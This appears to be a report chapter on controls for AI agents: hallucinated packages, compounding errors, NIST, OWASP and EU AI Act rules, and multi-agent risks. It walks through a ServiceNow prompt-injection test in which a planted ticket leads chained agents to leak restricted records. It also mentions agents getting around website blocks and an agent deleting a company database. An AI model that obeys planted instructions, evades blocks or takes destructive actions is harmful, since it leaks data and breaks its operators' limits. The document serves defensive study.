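Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. The name is well formed and plausible, so a reader can't tell from the text alone that the package doesn't exist.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected nearly 200,000 programming answers from five recent models and looked up the package names in the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The models had no access to the registries, so an agent that can search them might do better.

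An attacker can register an invented name and put malware in the package, a practice called slopsquatting. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware. Some of the other registrations may have come from researchers or defenders.

Suppose the accounts assistant writes a program to read a supplier's spreadsheet and the program requires an invented package. The checks would have these results:

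- **A format check** passes the name, because it follows the registry's naming rules.
- **A registry lookup** catches the name if nobody has registered it, but passes it if an attacker has.
- **A list of approved packages** blocks the name in either case, along with any genuine package the company hasn't reviewed.
- **A test run** fails if the package doesn't exist. If an attacker has registered the name, the test may run the malware, so it has to take place in a sandbox.
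- **A second model** may accept the name. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the package names invented by small models already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes, so a simple lookup would not flag them.

### How errors compound over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a payment run takes 20 steps, the assistant gets each step right 98% of the time, and one uncorrected error spoils the run. If the errors are independent, the chance of complete success is

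0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

Now suppose a check catches and repairs 80% of the errors before the next step begins. Each step then ends correctly with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.996, and the chance of complete success rises to

0.996²⁰ ≈ 92%.

This calculation assumes that the check never spoils correct work. Dastidar gives a more general formula. Let p be the chance that a step is right, c the share of errors the check catches, r the share of caught errors that get repaired, f the share of correct steps the check wrongly flags, and b the share of those that the attempted repair spoils. The chance that a step ends correctly is

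p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Because most steps are correct to begin with, even a modest false alarm rate can undo much of the benefit:

| Check after each step | Step ends correctly | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 67% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, no false alarms | 99.6% | 92% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, but flags 5% of correct steps and spoils a fifth of those | 98.6% | 76% |
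| Catches 20% of errors and repairs three quarters of those, as in Leni's spreadsheet tasks | 98.3% | 71% |

Real steps are not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. If errors cluster in a few difficult runs, more than 67% of runs could have no errors, while the difficult runs would have several. The calculation also ignores that some agents notice and correct their own mistakes.

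The timing of a check matters too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long tasks fail mainly because agents rarely catch and reverse an early mistake, rather than because they make more mistakes. If the accounts assistant opens the wrong supplier's record at step two, it could do the other 18 steps perfectly and still pay the wrong company.

The benefit also shrinks if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the checker shares half of the agent's errors and misses all of those, but repairs 80% of the rest. It then repairs 40% of all errors, and the chance of complete success is 0.988²⁰ ≈ 79% instead of 92%. Adding more checkers that miss the same errors could never raise that chance above 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. A comparison written in ordinary code could exceed that limit, provided it takes the amount from the invoice's data and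 not from the assistant's reading of it.

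## What do standards and laws require for a single agent?

Companies adopt these controls for agents mostly by choice. Nearly everything the US government has published about agents is voluntary for private companies. The binding rules come from broader laws. In the EU, the GDPR already applies to any agent that handles personal data, and from December 2027 the AI Act will add duties for agents in certain sensitive roles.

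### NIST's planned control overlays

NIST's main catalogue of security controls is Special Publication 800-53. US federal agencies must apply it to their computer systems, while private companies use it by choice or because a contract requires it. The catalogue covers computer systems in general, so NIST is writing overlays that adapt it to AI. According to NIST, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue requires organizations to keep audit records for a period they choose, and an overlay could set that period for agents.

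NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases, including separate ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST released the concept paper in August 2025. When it updated the page on 20 October 2026, the only overlay draft there was an outline for predictive AI from January. Companies therefore have no single-agent overlay to follow yet, and vendors can't truthfully claim to comply with one.

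The October update also renamed the project. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST has not altered its older publications, so finding all of its guidance means searching for both terms. The new name doesn't imply superhuman ability, since NIST's category of "predictive SI" includes ordinary software for reviewing résumés and credit applications.

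### Identity tenets for agents

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). An earlier concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Under the principles, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved in higher-stakes cases. The agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and a log that it can't alter should record its actions.

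Suppose the accounts assistant logs in with a clerk's password. If a supplier's bank account changes, the log shows the clerk's name, and investigators can't tell whether the clerk or the assistant made the change. If the assistant had its own identity, the log could show that it acted on the clerk's behalf. The company could also revoke the assistant's access without locking out the clerk.

NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The term "guardrails" usually refers to the instructions, filters and classifiers meant to keep a model from misbehaving. In the AutoDojo results, limits on actions held up better than filters, which supports NIST's view.

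The tenets also depend on one another. Biometric Update gives the example of the confused deputy problem, which takes several tenets to prevent, including least privilege and a record of delegated authority. If the assistant serves both a junior clerk and a manager, it needs permissions broad enough for the manager's tasks, and the clerk could ask it to do things that only the manager is allowed to do. A record of who delegated each task lets the payment system check that person's rights as well as the assistant's.

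NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans to publish a practice guide with example implementations. In what appears to be the first post in the series, NIST describes many of the underlying problems as the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. For example, the long-lived token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database would have been bad practice before agents existed.

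### Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

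They advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A summary in the National Law Review lists further steps to take after an incident. Investigators should keep the tool calls that the harness rejected as well as those it ran. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting the agent, its operator should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The accounts company could connect the repaired assistant to a test copy of the payment system and give it the original email.

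The same article, by two lawyers, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If so, they could matter in court without becoming law.

#### Why the definition leaves out prompt injection

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the means of human oversight or the limits its operator set on the task. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A footnote classes actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them.

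A second footnote helps explain this choice by distinguishing control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. A hijacked agent has an outside attacker behind it, and security teams already have procedures for attacks. If an agent breaks its limits without an attacker, investigators have to look for the cause in its training, its instructions or the task.

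| Event at the accounts company | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The assistant obeys a planted sentence and changes a bank account | No, because an attacker directed it, but it would normally be a cybersecurity incident |
| A website refuses the assistant's request, and it finds a way around the block | Yes, if the action is significant |
| The assistant tries to delete a supplier record without permission, and the database refuses | Probably a near-miss, which the agencies define separately |
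| The assistant drafts 1,900 for an invoice of 1,090 | Probably not, because it broke no limit on its task |

The definition is hard to apply in the first hours of an incident because it depends on the cause, which staff may not know yet. A changed bank account looks the same in the payment system whether the assistant followed instructions in an email or made its own decision. In either case, the company would have to stop the assistant, withdraw its credentials and save the logs.

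In a TechRadar opinion article, Mitiga's co-founder criticizes the exclusion as a blind spot for companies that deploy agents. The exclusion would be a blind spot if a company copied the definition into its own reporting rules, because staff might leave out every hijacking. But NIST is planning other guidance that should cover hijacking. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to revise its general guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines.

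The revision will have to address detection as well as definitions. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also said that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can act through many connected services.

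### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks that many security teams use as checklists. The lists have no legal force. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) notes that OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models.

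OWASP's 2025 list for those applications also includes disclosure of sensitive information, misinformation and "excessive agency", which it divides into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The accounts assistant would have too many functions if its email tool could delete messages when the assistant only needs to read them. It would have too many permissions if its login could edit bank details, and too much autonomy if it could release large payments without a clerk's approval.

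In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents:

| Risk on OWASP's list | How it could arise at the accounts company |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A planted sentence replaces the user's request |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The assistant uses its email tool to send out bank details |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A junior clerk gets the assistant to use a manager's permissions |
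| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool that the assistant relies on contains malware |
| Unexpected code execution | A supplier's spreadsheet leads the assistant to run a harmful program |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier's bank affects payments weeks later |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | The assistant accepts a forged message from another agent |
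| Cascading failures | A wrong invoice total spreads to the agents that forecast cash and order stock |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing summary leads a clerk to approve a bad payment |
| Rogue agents | The assistant pursues something other than its assigned task |

Most of these can happen with one agent. Insecure communication between agents requires a second agent, and cascading failures are most likely where several agents or systems depend on one another. Neither list sets a pass mark, so a company can use them to look for missing controls but not to prove that its controls work.

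### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its duties on logging, robustness and deployment apply to "high-risk" systems, a classification that depends mainly on a system's purpose. One group of high-risk systems serves purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruiting staff or assessing a person's creditworthiness. The other group is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never those that profile people.

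An assistant that pays supplier invoices is almost certainly not high-risk, but it could become so if the company also used it to screen job applicants or decide which private customers may buy on credit. A company that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose can also become its "provider", the Act's term for the developer responsible for it. It would then have more duties than a "deployer", which only uses the system.

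| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | Provider | Build the system to log events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

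Under Article 15, a robust system can cope with errors and faults, including those that arise from its contact with people or other systems. The article's cybersecurity duty covers outsiders' attempts to change a system's behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model err. That description seems to fit prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. The article also doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so a provider whose agent resists 98% of attacks can't tell from the article alone whether that is enough and will have to look to technical standards for detail.

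In the customer-refund example described earlier, the company keeps two logs and deletes full prompts after 30 days. If the assistant were high-risk, the longer-lasting log would have to contain everything the Act requires because of the six-month minimum. For deployers, that minimum does not apply where other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a company can use the articles for planning but has no duty under them.

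### Why multi-agent systems need separate rules

A test of software from ServiceNow, whose customers use it to manage support tickets and other business records, illustrates why NIST lists multi-agent systems separately. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in November 2025. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such platforms, carried out the test:

1. Costello set up an account that could create tickets but not read other users' tickets. He planted an instruction in a new ticket.
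2. An administrator used an agent that reads and categorizes tickets, and the agent read the planted instruction.
3. That agent enlisted a second one, which could read and change records.
4. The second agent copied text from a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where his account could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Access rules stopped Costello's account from opening the restricted ticket but did not stop the agents, because the agents ran with the administrator's rights. In other tests, agents emailed data out or gave an attacker's account administrator rights.

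ServiceNow's default settings group agents deployed in the same channel into one team and let them find each other. The company told Costello that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*.

AppOmni recommends having a person review each use of a tool that changes records or sends email. That could have stopped the copying if the administrator had read the request carefully, but Anthropic's study of approvals gives reason to doubt that this would have happened. AppOmni also advises splitting agents into small teams with narrow duties. This works even if nobody notices the attack, because a hijacked agent can enlist only the other agents on its team.

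Testing each agent separately could have missed the problem. On its own, the categorizing agent might have failed to carry out the instruction because it lacked the tools to change records, and a tester could have counted that as a successful defence. The second agent might also have passed, since its job was to update records on request. The leak came from the connection between the two agents, together with the administrator's rights.

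*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, treats the control of single agents as a baseline and studies the failures that arise when agents interact. Testing one agent alone can't show how a compromise would spread between agents, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If each of ten agents can call any other, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways for one to call another and 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible chains of three different agents.

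Reid and colleagues also distinguish systems by who governs the agents. One organization may control all the agents, several organizations may share a set of rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet with no central authority. The ServiceNow case belongs to the first group, where a customer can separate the agents by changing its own settings. If the accounts assistant began negotiating payment dates with a supplier's agent, the company could still limit its own assistant but would need the supplier's cooperation to test the two together.
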